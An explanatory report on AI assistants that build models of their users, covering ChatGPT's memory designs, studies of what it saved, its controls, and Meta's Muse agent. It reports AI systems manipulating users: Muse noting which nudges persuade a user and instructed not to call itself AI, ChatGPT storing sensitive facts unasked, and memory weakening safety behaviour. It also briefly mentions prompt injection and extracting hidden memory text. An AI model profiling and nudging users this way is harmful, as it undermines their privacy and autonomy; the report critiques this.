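# AI systems that adapt to a user's inferred state: the risks, and what review and rollback would have to cover

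## How an AI system forms and uses a picture of its user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Some also work as agents, which can take actions such as sending an email or buying a ticket. All run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast quantity of text to continue whatever text it receives. Early versions kept no memory of previous conversations. Many now keep notes about their users, guess what those users feel or want, and adjust their answers accordingly.

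An inferred user state is a system's guess about what a user feels, attends to, wants or intends, as opposed to what the user has stated. An adaptation is any change in the system's behaviour towards one user that results from what it holds or guesses about that user. The user model is everything in the system that represents the user, in whatever form. "Guess" is shorthand for the result of a calculation and does not imply any view on whether machines can have beliefs.

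### What a user states and what a system infers

An emotional state is what someone feels. If a user who has been writing in full paragraphs suddenly answers "fine, whatever", the system guesses that they are irritated. An attentional state is what someone is focusing on or has missed. If a user asks something that the last answer settled in its fourth paragraph, the system guesses that they stopped reading early. An intentional state is a goal. If a user asks how late the corner pharmacy stays open, the system guesses that they plan to go there tonight.

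Nobody can observe a user's state directly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats each message as partial and noisy evidence of a hidden state that includes the user's goals, emotions and attention. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) expresses the same idea with p(o | s), the probability that a user in state s writes the words o. The system receives only o and must infer s. In a second term, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), the user's state depends on their previous state and the assistant's previous action, so the assistant's replies help produce the state it must infer next.

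Understanding language requires some of this guessing. *LifeSim* (2026) separates explicit intentions, what a user directly asks for, from implicit ones, the unstated needs that a good answer has to meet. But a system can also infer far more than the request requires. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had a language model play each person in a chat about their troubles, with instructions to treat personal details as private. Another model then tried to infer 21 facts about the person from the transcript alone. It offered answers for about nine of the 21, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time.

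The success rate varied widely by type of fact. First guesses were right in 93.5% of cases for marital status but only 39.6% for how often the person got social or emotional support. The simulated users were also unusually forthcoming about their mental health, with 86% giving some evidence of how depressed they were, compared with 27% of clients in real counselling transcripts. The researchers counted a fact as disclosed whenever the guessing model found evidence for it, so the 76.5% includes both facts the users plainly stated and facts the model inferred.

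### Where a user model can sit

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training. In an ordinary chat product, they are the same for every user and do not change during conversations. Anything specific to one user therefore has to reach the model another way, usually as text.

The simplest place for a system to hold information about its user is the current conversation. A model can take into account only the text in its context window, which is limited in length, so chat products resend the earlier messages with each new one. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the provider, comes before the messages, and some products let users add their own preferences to it. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties organisation, compares this short-term memory to sticky notes.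 The context can also include things the user never typed. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, adds the email address of the user's account.

Saved memory consists of separate written notes (such as "is vegetarian") that the product stores outside the model and places in later conversations. When there are too many notes to include them all, the product can use retrieval, which searches for notes similar in meaning to the new message and adds only those to the context window.

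Synthesised memory is a description of the user that a background process writes and rewrites from many conversations, without being asked to remember particular things. ChatGPT now relies mainly on this method, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the system. The user sees this description through a memory summary, an overview page that may be incomplete.

A user model can consist entirely of numbers. A classifier, which sorts its input into categories, typically returns a score, such as 0.8 for "under eighteen". The product compares the score with a threshold and behaves accordingly. Sampson and Bogen describe related systems that compress a person's behaviour into a long string of numbers, and warn that it can be difficult to tell which of the person's characteristics the numbers encode.

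As a language model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers at every layer of its network, and some of them encode guesses about the user that appear nowhere in the text. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found a readable user model of this sort in several open-weight chatbots, whose weights anyone can download. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, edited this kind of user model. In their illustration, changing the inferred income from middle to low moves the chatbot's travel suggestions towards cheaper options, although the user has typed nothing new. With one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, their edits flipped the targeted guess in 78% of tests, but they also flipped other guesses about the same user 37% of the time.

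Finally, training can build a picture of users into the model's weights. In training on feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which answer people prefer, and training adjusts the assistant's weights towards answers that score well. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* that the usual version has a single reward model for the whole population and so assumes that everyone has the same preferences. The resulting weights hold a picture of users in general. Sampson and Bogen think a provider could conceivably train a copy of the model on one person's history, but they report that such extra training is mostly used for whole groups or professions.

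*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts memory by whether it is held in text, weights or hidden activity, a distinction that matters to users. *MAPLE* (2026) describes an imaginary user, Sarah, who prefers code examples to prose. If the system stores this preference as a note, Sarah can read, correct or delete it. If training has built it into the weights, the answers may feel natural to her, but she has no entry to open. Hidden activity is typically gone when the session ends. Review is therefore much easier for text than for the other two. Review here means that users can inspect what a system stores and infers about them, see how it affected a response, and correct it.

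### One message, followed for a week

Suppose a user types, "I can't sleep, the rent is due again." The user has stated only that they can't sleep, that rent is due, and that this has happened before. They haven't made a request, mentioned their income or named a feeling.

To reply, the model needs some guess about what the message is for. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to score messages from 0 to 1 on what the writer might be seeking, including emotional support, company, information and practical help. If the rent message scores high on emotional support, the reply will be sympathetic. If it scores high on information, the reply might explain how to ask a landlord for more time. The guess seems to lean toward validation. When the researchers had models describe, in their own words, the people who wrote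 personal-advice questions, the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". But people asked about the same questions expected more objective information from an AI than from another person.

The product may then save a note about the user. "Sleeps badly when the rent is due" stays close to the user's words, but "anxious, low income" is two inferences. The second could easily be false, since the user may earn well and have a flatmate who never pays on time. Reviewers could only tell the two notes apart later if the product kept a record of provenance, showing which source each inference came from, who or what wrote it, and when. Without that record, "low income" would look the same as something the user said. A later update may also merge it with other notes, making the original sentence even harder to trace.

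A week later, the user asks where to take their sister for a birthday dinner. The system retrieves the note about money because cost is relevant to the choice, and the assistant suggests two noodle bars and a picnic. This is tactful if the guess was right, but if it was wrong, the user gets a worse list and has no way of knowing that a better one existed, because neither they nor the assistant mentioned a budget.

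A system's guess about its user may also have been right at the time but become outdated. Chao and colleagues wrote 400 test cases of this kind. In their main example, a user says they cycle to work every day, mentions months later that they have broken a leg, and then asks for help with their commute. The second message doesn't explicitly contradict the first. The best score among the models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 55.2%. The models often found the newer message but didn't act on it.

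### What adaptation is good for

The clearest benefit is better advice. OpenAI gives the example of a diver who asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure "for my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT produces a general checklist and leaves the diver to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it starts from the diver's camera, housing and lights, recommends a specific trigger, and warns that no single trigger will probably work with both makes of light. OpenAI chose the example itself, but the difference is real. Users also have to repeat themselves less, which helps on long projects.

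Help can also come at a better moment. In another of OpenAI's examples, a traveller back from Singapore asks for takeaway food that is still open, and the version with up-to-date memory looks near the traveller's home. An assistant that guesses a user is distressed could likewise offer support before being asked. In *Concepts in AI Governance*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-privacy non-profit, Berrick and Gray (2025) mention tutors that track what a student has grasped. They also report that some researchers think a mental-health system must understand the user's present emotional state to be effective.

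Sampson and Bogen add that people who otherwise get little individual help may gain the most. They also show that the same guess about a user can both help and harm them. A system that simplifies its explanations for someone with limited English becomes more useful to that person, but it harms them if it also suggests a narrower range of jobs because of the same guess.

### What can go wrong

The possible harms are these:

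- A wrong inference makes the system answer somebody who does not exist, as when it takes a user for poor because of the region they live in.
- Flattery, or sycophancy, is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy or good advice, and Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, found that stored memories can feed it.
- Manipulation becomes easier for anyone who knows what moves a particular person, and Bogen, in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, expects commercial pressure to push AI companies that way.
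- Safety behaviour can weaken because harmless facts in memory make a harmful request look legitimate, an effect that *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) calls "intent legitimation".
- Sensitive facts can travel from one setting to another, so that, in an example from Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, a medical detail surfaces in a work email and discloses a disability to an employer.
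- A system that behaves differently for each user is hard to test, because the risk comes from the model together with what it has accumulated about a person, and the usual tests examine the model alone.

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. When the user was a well-known AI figure, the model was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. The shift is small, and the researchers do not think it is obviously harmful. But the model's written reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials, and many safety tests use invented names, so a tester could miss a much larger effect of the same kind.

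### Personalisation and personality

Some of an assistant's noticeable traits come from its own personality rather than from a model of its user. Berrick and Gray use "personalisation" for features that adapt to an individual's preferences, behaviour, history or context, and "personality" for the human-like traits of the system itself, such as a dry or cheerful manner. Meta AI is personalising when it offers egg-free recipes because it remembers that a user is vegan. Anthropic was setting a personality when it instructed Claude Opus 4 to skip the flattery and answer directly, because the instruction applied to every user.

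Personalisation and human-like design overlap in practice. A warm manner encourages people to confide in a system, which can store what they say in memory. When a user asks for a blunter assistant, personalisation gives the system a personality. Berrick and Gray treat the two separately mainly because personalisation tests the limits of privacy, data-protection and consumer law, while human-like systems unsettle ideas about relationships.

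It is useful to distinguish an assistant's memory of a user from its training because the same symptom can need different repairs. An assistant may flatter one user because of a note in that user's memory, or flatter everyone because of how its provider trained it. A rollback is a return to an earlier state. In the first case, it means restoring that user's memory. In the second, it means restoring an earlier version of the model that the provider serves to everyone, since deleting notes would not undo the training.

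## ChatGPT's memory, from saved notes to background summaries

OpenAI's ChatGPT has had three memory designs since 2024. The first was a list of short notes that users could read in full. The second kept the list and added a description of the user, which a background process wrote from old conversations. Users could not browse this description. The third, from June 2026, makes the description the main form of memory and shows users a summary of it.

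### How each design writes and uses memory

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a small test of saved memories in February, and the feature launched in April. While answering, the model can call an internal tool, labelled "bio" in ChatGPT's logs, that stores a sentence about the user for later conversations. In one of OpenAI's examples, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the parent later wants a birthday card for her, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. The notes are stored separately from chats, so deleting a chat does not delete the notes made from it. From September 2024, ChatGPT showed "Memory updated" when it changed the notes, with a link to the full list.

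The notes did not update themselves, so a note that the user's birthday party is next Saturday would be out of date once the party had passed. Space was also limited, and BGR, a technology news site, told readers they would have to delete old notes to make room for new ones. In October 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT rank the notes automatically. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget* explains that recent topics move up the ranking and neglected ones move down but are not erased.

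OpenAI had already introduced the second design in April 2025, when it let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats through the first version of a background process it calls "dreaming". BGR reported that the feature was on by default outside Europe and worked only if saved memories were also on.

In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025), a programmer who uses AI systems heavily, describes asking ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume and getting back a picture with a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay". When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned being there before. He then used a prompt circulating online to make ChatGPT print the text it held about him. The text covered his town, his fondness for pelicans, the programming languages he works in and his habit of double-checking figures. It also contained statistics he had never typed, such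 as his average message length and a count of recent messages, with 30 rated "good interaction quality" and nine rated bad.

Drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, Willison concluded that ChatGPT placed this description at the start of every new chat. He thought it was a fairly good summary of his history, but he objected to having no control over it, whereas he could browse the old notes and delete the unhelpful ones. He also had to repeat a test of whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, because the model already had his town from earlier chats.

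The June 2026 version is a rebuilt form of dreaming. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes its output as continuous prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. The process updates the text as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". It also draws on more sources. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the current help page, lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve a response, and can use it in web searches, for example by adding the user's diet to a restaurant search.

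OpenAI reports that it cut the computing needed to serve dreaming to free users about fivefold, which made it practical to offer them the new system. Where the option is available, users can still switch back to the list of notes, which OpenAI now calls "legacy".

### What OpenAI's tests reward

OpenAI scores memory on three abilities. The Decoder and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* report these results, with no 2024 figure for staying current:

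| Ability | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming | 2026: rebuilt dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

In the recall test, the prompt requires a fact from the user's past, and a response passes if it uses that fact correctly. In the preference test, a vegetarian might ask for meal ideas, and the suggestions should be vegetarian. In the test of staying current, the right answer depends on how much time has passed. Scores have improved a lot, but the newest system still fails about one recall prompt in six and a quarter of the prompts about time.

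The tests mostly cover situations where memory should help. They allow for some restraint, since OpenAI counts "don't bring up Stan again" as a preference. But none of the three goals covers cases like Willison's dog picture, where the system should not have used memory at all. A system that added the user's home town to every picture could still do well on the tests. The goals also leave out whether a stored inference was true, whether it was too sensitive to keep, and whether a user's correction lasts.

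An outdated memory of a trip is also easy to detect, because the date is enough to establish that July is over. The cyclist with the broken leg, from the tests by Chao and colleagues, is a harder case, because no date indicates that the cycling has stopped. A score of 75.1% on OpenAI's test doesn't guarantee that the background process would detect that change.

### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

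*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the memories ChatGPT saved about 80 real users. The users requested their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and donated it to the researchers. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online crowdsourcing platform, and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Fifty-eight of the users were men. Twenty-seven users lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe.

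The exports record every use of the bio tool, so the researchers could pair each saved memory with the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the 80 people. The conversations that produced them contained 22,971 user messages, so about one memory was saved for every eleven messages.

The researchers searched the messages in these exports that triggered memory entries for words such as "remember", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request, and the paper attributes the other 96% of entries to ChatGPT alone. The listed search terms are all English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed requests in Italian or German, though it would have to have missed many to change the overall result. The result contradicts OpenAI's later account that saved memories relied on strong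 cues, such as an instruction to remember something.

The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the GDPR's definitions and had it label every memory entry. It labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data and put 7% in the law's special categories, which include health, religion and ethnic origin. Among the users studied, 91% had personal data somewhere in their memories, 54% had special-category data, and 35% had something about their health.

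The 28% figure is rough. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but they agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. That is weak agreement, because if 28% of entries do contain personal data, answering "no" every time would be correct for 72% of them.

Even so, the special-category entries are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2024 statement that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details and other sensitive information unless the user asked. About 144 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were in this group. Even if all 84 detected requests had concerned sensitive matters, about 60 of these entries would have had no detected request behind them. According to OpenAI's current help page, sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it.

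Dash and colleagues also sorted the memory entries by mental state, using seven categories that psychologists developed for research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. GPT-4o labeled 52% of entries with at least one of the seven. The shares below add up to more than 100% because an entry could fall into several categories.

| Category | What it covers | An entry from the study, in short | Share of the entries with any mental state |
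|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | Preferences, wishes and goals | Strongly wants to make meaningful changes in his life | 73% |
| Intentions | Commitment to doing something | Wants to work on self-regulation | 16% |
| Emotions | Feelings | Has felt lonely at times, despite friends and family | 14% |
| Beliefs | Views of the world or oneself, and values | Relies on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach and money is short | 11% |
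| Knowledge | Awareness of a fact | Has learned what a Gantt chart is | 7% |
| Percepts | Experiences and perceptions | Finds that marijuana slows them down | 7% |
| Non-literal communication | Figures of speech, tone | Says their hair looks like a basket of bananas | 2% |

People and the model agreed much more often here, 93% of the time on average, and the two human annotators agreed with each other 96% of the time. But the categories are less clearly defined than these rates suggest. It is hard to see why wanting to change one's life counts as a desire while wanting to work on self-regulation counts as an intention.

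The kinds of entries matter more than their total number. Nearly all the psychological entries record what a person wants or plans. Emotions appear in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries. The researchers attribute this to the product's purpose, because they think an assistant that helps someone over months has more use for their goals than for a passing mood. The pattern also fits OpenAI's stated policy of favoring lasting details over temporary ones. A note that a user is lonely is an exception, but it may do the most damage if it remains after the loneliness has passed.

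The paper reports that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users said. That figure measures how many of the words in each memory also occur in a comparison text. The overlap was 47% when the comparison text was only the message that triggered the memory. It rose to 63% after adding the user's earlier messages from the same conversation, to 70% after adding earlier memories from that conversation, and to 84% after adding memories from all past conversations.

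So in the 84% figure, ChatGPT's own earlier notes count as evidence for its later ones. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana," which is a reasonable guess. Under the broadest comparison, that guess would then help support the next note about the user's taste in music.

In a second, more informative check, GPT-4o compared each memory with the user's history and judged whether the history supported it. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. On a sample of 50, it agreed with the human annotators 93.7% of the time. Some of the apparent inventions had an innocent cause. In one case, GPT-4o found no support for a user's name, but the user had uploaded a file that it never saw. Outright fabrication therefore looks rare in this collection and inference fairly common, though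 the notes don't mark which memories were inferred or fabricated.

### A warning before the message is sent

Dash and colleagues also built a protective tool called Attribution Shield. It takes a message the user is about to send, predicts what memory ChatGPT might write from it, warns about sensitive content and suggests a rewording. For example, it rewords "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. The tool runs on open-weight models of 20 to 32 billion parameters, which the researchers either fine-tuned on five users' data or gave ten examples.

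The predictions were reasonably close to ChatGPT's real memories, scoring about 60% on a measure of similarity in meaning. When the researchers ran the predictor on all the messages, 35% of the memories from the example-based version and about 32% from the fine-tuned version contained sensitive information, compared with 28% of ChatGPT's own. A somewhat larger share of ChatGPT's notes would therefore have been sensitive if it had written one for every message.

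The rewording test used only about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that 94.4% of the fine-tuned rewordings and all of the example-based ones tied the content less closely to the user. Human annotators thought the answers remained useful in 87% of the fine-tuned cases and 91% of the example-based ones. But the sensitive details in a message are often the ones the assistant needs to give a useful answer. In one of the paper's examples, a woman lists her symptoms and a high blood-sugar reading to ask whether she might have diabetes. The fine-tuned model's version replaces all this with a mention of her personal data and symptoms, which leaves the assistant without the information it needs to answer. A temporary chat would let her include those details without creating a memory.

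### A larger and more mundane collection

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella analysed a separate and much larger collection of 12,112 memories from 766 people, including users in India, Brazil and Pakistan. The findings are less alarming overall. About 65% of the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the person works. Typical entries record that someone is learning Python or likes bullet points.

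This appears to conflict with the finding that half of all memories are psychological, mostly because the two analyses define their categories differently. Dash and colleagues class preferences as desires, and so as mental states, while Garimella classes them as mundane. "User prefers concise answers" could therefore count towards the 52% of memories that are psychological in one study and the 65% that are mundane in the other. The results are close where they can be compared directly. Garimella found names in 14.6% of memories, and Dash and colleagues found them in 41% of the entries with personal data, or about 11% of all entries. Garimella also found signs of an explicit request in only 0.6% of memories, so the earlier 96% figure doesn't depend on one group of Prolific users.

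In the larger collection, Garimella counted 84 highly sensitive memories, or 0.7%, spread over 46 users. One contained a working database username and password from a student's homework. Another recorded mortgage arrears and a threat of foreclosure. Medical entries listed drugs with their doses. The users had typed this to get help with a problem, and the bio tool kept it after the problem was over.

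Garimella had not expected to find so much about other people. More than a quarter of the users had memories that identified someone else, such as a child, an ex-partner or a colleague, and there were 703 of these memories in total. The people identified can't open the user's list of memories, and most don't know they are on it.

Entries that are harmless separately can also identify someone when combined. For example, a city, an employer and a spouse's first name may together be enough to find a person. In Garimella's labelling, 83% of the 577 users with at least three memories were at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% were at high risk.

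These figures deserve more caution than those of Dash and colleagues. GPT-5 did the labelling, and Garimella checked some of the results by eye but does not report how closely the labels agreed with those of human annotators. Garimella calls the work a first pass, done in a few hours for under ten dollars. The "medium risk" rating is especially uncertain because it came from a model and nobody tested it by trying to identify the users.

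A more important limit is that both collections contain only saved memories, which the bio tool wrote under the older design. Neither includes the description that dreaming writes, which is now ChatGPT's main memory. Dash and colleagues published in February 2026, four months before the redesign, so their percentages can't be carried over to a system that draws on whole conversations, files and email without waiting for a request.

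### What the controls change and what they leave

OpenAI gives users many controls. Which ones appear depends on plan, region and platform.

| Control | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Memory summary | Shows a high-level view of what ChatGPT may use | Details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually |
| Sources, below a response | Shows chats, notes, instructions, files or emails that contributed, and may let the user open them or mark them as not relevant | Other factors that shaped the response |
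| Correction | Changes the remembered information | The chat, file or email with the old version |
| "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references | The original source |
| Deleting a saved memory | Stops its use in future personalisation | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Deleting a chat | Removes the conversation | Any separate saved memory made from it |
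| "Delete and turn off memory" | Clears what the summary shows and switches memory off | Past chats |
| Version history | Restores saved memories from an earlier date | The chats, files and emails behind them |
| Temporary chat | Creates no memories and by default uses none | Everything already in memory |

OpenAI says that the summary does not include everything ChatGPT remembers and that Sources may not show every factor behind a response. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the information shown in the summary, but OpenAI does not explain what happens to remembered details that the summary left out.

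The "Don't mention this again" button reduces references to a fact, but an assistant can be influenced by a fact without referring to it, so the button may do less than a user expects. In the earlier example of the birthday dinner, the harm came from a budget that nobody mentioned. OpenAI does not say whether the button would also keep a wrong guess about someone's income from shortening their list of restaurants. It also suggests telling ChatGPT not to use the information, which addresses that influence directly, although ChatGPT might not comply.

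A user who wants to remove every trace of an old debt has to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they discussed it, because ChatGPT can draw on either. OpenAI tells users to check the summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. A connected Gmail account, for example, may contain a letter from the bank. Disconnecting Gmail stops future access but doesn't remove past chats that already used the letter. Archiving a chat used to help, and Willison recommended it in 2025 for keeping silly conversations out of memory, but OpenAI now includes archived chats among the places to check.

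Switching memory off doesn't delete old chats, and if the user later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from them. ChatGPT also continues to use context for some limited safety purposes while memory is off.

Temporary chats originally used no memory, did not appear in the chat history and were not used for training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe two additions from August. Before starting a temporary chat, users can now choose to let it draw on their existing memory, and they can save the chat afterwards. Saving turns it into a regular chat, which memory can then use. Someone who saves a chat for its useful answer about a medical problem therefore also makes the problem available to later conversations.

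Project-only memory is the better tool for keeping subjects apart. It lets chats in one project refer to each other but to nothing outside the project. Willison asked for this in May 2025, and OpenAI released it that August.

### Whether the summary made review easier

Users can now see and correct more of what ChatGPT remembers than they could under the 2025 design. Back then, their settings showed a list of saved notes, but they could see a second, much longer description only by asking ChatGPT for it. That description now has its own page, and users can correct it in their own words. The Sources feature is also an advance, because the old list showed what ChatGPT had stored but didn't show which note had affected a particular answer.

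OpenAI justifies the change by saying that the list needed too much upkeep. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT’s memory works* quotes the company as saying that saved memories "often became stale" and reports that they could contradict one another. The argument is fair. Garimella points out that people can delete a memory only if they know to look for it, and more people may read a short summary in plain prose than a list of 200 notes.

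For users who do look, however, the original list was easier to check. The notes were the stored memory itself, so a user who read them all had read the whole memory. The summary is an overview of something larger, and even a careful reader can't know what it leaves out. It also keeps changing, so a page the user approves on Monday may be different by Friday, while a saved note stayed the same until someone or something edited it.

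Errors have also become harder to trace. Dash and colleagues could trace each saved memory to one message. But a sentence that a background process distils from thirty conversations doesn't come from any single message, and it may combine something the user said with something the process inferred. Sources can point to a chat that contributed to a response, but that doesn't explain how a particular sentence got into the description.

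OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a separate switch for chat history, available on some accounts, that lets people keep their saved notes while stopping ChatGPT from drawing on other conversations. In *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, several people report that this switch vanished when they went back to the older system of saved memories. One complains that theories from an unrelated conversation keep turning up in a research project. Another writes that OpenAI's support staff insisted the switch was still there, then asked for screen recordings. A handful of complaints can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that these users valued having a list that contained only what they had agreed to keep.

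The new memory is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, and OpenAI tells organisations not to enter protected health information when using it.

The clearest loss is the ability to restore an earlier version. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*, as it stood in December 2025, users could open a history of their saved memories and restore the version from an earlier date. The current help page lists version history only among the controls for saved memories. If the newer background summary has become inaccurate over the past month, a user can correct it piece by piece or delete it and start again, but the page lists no way to restore an earlier version.

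## Meta's Muse, an agent that learns which prompts move its user

ChatGPT mostly uses its memory when someone asks it a question. Muse, Meta's personal agent, also uses what it remembers to decide when to contact people and what to suggest. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026, at first only for people aged 18 and over in the United States (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Reuters reported that by mid-November it had more than 10 million downloads and about a quarter of account holders were returning each day (Paul, 2026, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*).

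### What Meta built

Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate prices, and it continues working after the user closes the app. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes how it can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list, adjust a training plan when other parts of the user's life change, and recall what each friend doesn't eat before sending dinner invitations. An assistant could do little of this unprompted without a detailed picture of its user.

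Meta gives each user a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software in its data centres, which holds both the agent and the user's data. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), by a Meta vice-president, explains that the agent runs in a sealed-off part of this machine and never receives real passwords. A separate program called the Sentinel checks everything the agent tries to send out. Other models look for prompt injection, in which text hidden in an email or web page hijacks the agent. Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys something, and it shows users a log of what it has done and plans to do.

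These protections limit the damage from attackers and clumsy actions. They barely affect what Muse learns about its user, because that learning happens inside the machine and is part of the design.

### What TIME found in the instructions

Meta lets users browse the files on their virtual machine, including the instructions that tell Muse how to behave. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed those instructions a month after the launch. Every hour, Muse updates pages about the user and the people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read. It infers the user's goals, including those the user has "not said out loud". It also notes which kinds of prompt work best on the user, and the instructions give this example of an entry: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Each night it analyses the day's conversations.

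Meta did not dispute any of this, so there is little doubt that it designed Muse to learn which prompts move its users. The instructions show what Meta told the agent to do, but they can't establish how often real agents write such notes, whether the notes are accurate, or whether the nudges change what users do. The line about 10 PM is an example in a prompt, and TIME does not present it as a note about an actual user.

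Meta also instructs Muse to "strengthen your relationship" with users by adapting how it talks and picking up inside jokes and memorable phrases. Part of this is personality in Berrick and Gray's sense, since every copy of Muse is told "You are becoming someone" and, in voice mode, never to call itself "AI" or mention that it lacks emotions. But the jokes are adaptations, because they differ for each user, and they make the agent feel more like a friend to the person it is learning to prompt.

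### From a remembered fact to a learned nudge

Here is how such a loop could run for an imaginary user:

1. The agent observes. The user mentions that their old swimming club has reopened, and their calendar has several free mornings.
2. It guesses a goal. The user has not asked for help with anything, but the agent infers that they would like to get fit again.
3. It nudges. On Monday at 8 AM it sends the club's full timetable and gets no reply. On Thursday at 10:20 PM it sends one line, offering to book a lane for the next morning, and the user accepts.
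4. It records the response, noting that a short message late in the evening worked better than a long one at breakfast.
5. It adjusts. The next suggestion is short and arrives late, whether it concerns swimming or a new phone contract.

A saved memory such as "used to swim" describes the user, who knows whether it is true. The note from the fourth step is harder to review because it describes the agent's effect on the user. Most people don't know whether they are easier to persuade at 10:20 PM, so a user who reads the note may not know whether to correct it.

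A note about nudges can do harm because it is accurate, unlike the guess about money in the earlier birthday dinner example, which led to a worse list of restaurants because it was wrong. If the note correctly identifies the hour when someone stops arguing, it will help the agent get bad suggestions accepted as well as good ones.

The note could also easily be wrong, because one person supplies very little data. Suppose the agent sends four suggestions in the morning and four after 10 PM, and the user accepts one of the morning suggestions and three of the late ones. If the user was going to accept four of the eight anyway and the hour made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the late suggestions about 24% of the time (17 in 70). Once the agent acts on the note and stops sending suggestions in the morning, it also stops collecting the evidence that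 could prove the note wrong.

To record that a user responds "better" to something, an agent needs a measure of success. It can count a reply or a booking within seconds, but finding out whether the user was glad of the suggestion a month later takes much more work. An agent that measures success by replies will learn to get replies. Short messages after 10 PM may work because the user finally has time to plan, or because they are tired and agreeing is easier than thinking, and the agent would write the same note in both cases.

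An agent told to strengthen a relationship could reasonably treat a user who keeps coming back as a success. Engagement, meaning time spent with a product, could then become one of its aims without anybody writing it down. Training a model on users' approval has a similar weakness. TIME does not report how Muse decides that a nudge has worked, and nothing it found shows that Meta told the agent to maximise time spent. Meta does have a commercial interest in users coming back. Paul describes Muse as the centrepiece of the company's plan to earn billions of dollars from AI.

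The word "agent" may mislead users, because people expect an agent, such as a lawyer or a literary agent, to work for the client. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, warns in *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that an AI agent has no such duty to act in its user's best interest. Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what Muse does.

### Lessons that leave the machine

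Some of what an agent learns about one user is meant to help with others. According to the instructions, "Muse agents across many VMs [virtual machines] teach each other through shared lessons." Agents must first remove names and other identifying details. TIME suggests they might share lessons about when nudges are most persuasive. Meta replied that it uses these de-identified lessons to improve the product as a whole and does not pass them directly from one user's machine to another's.

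That may be a good answer to the privacy concern, but removing a name doesn't make a lesson about persuasion less effective. A lesson such as "people who have just missed a deadline accept more offers of help" identifies nobody and could work on thousands of people. The person it came from couldn't take it back by deleting a note in their own files.

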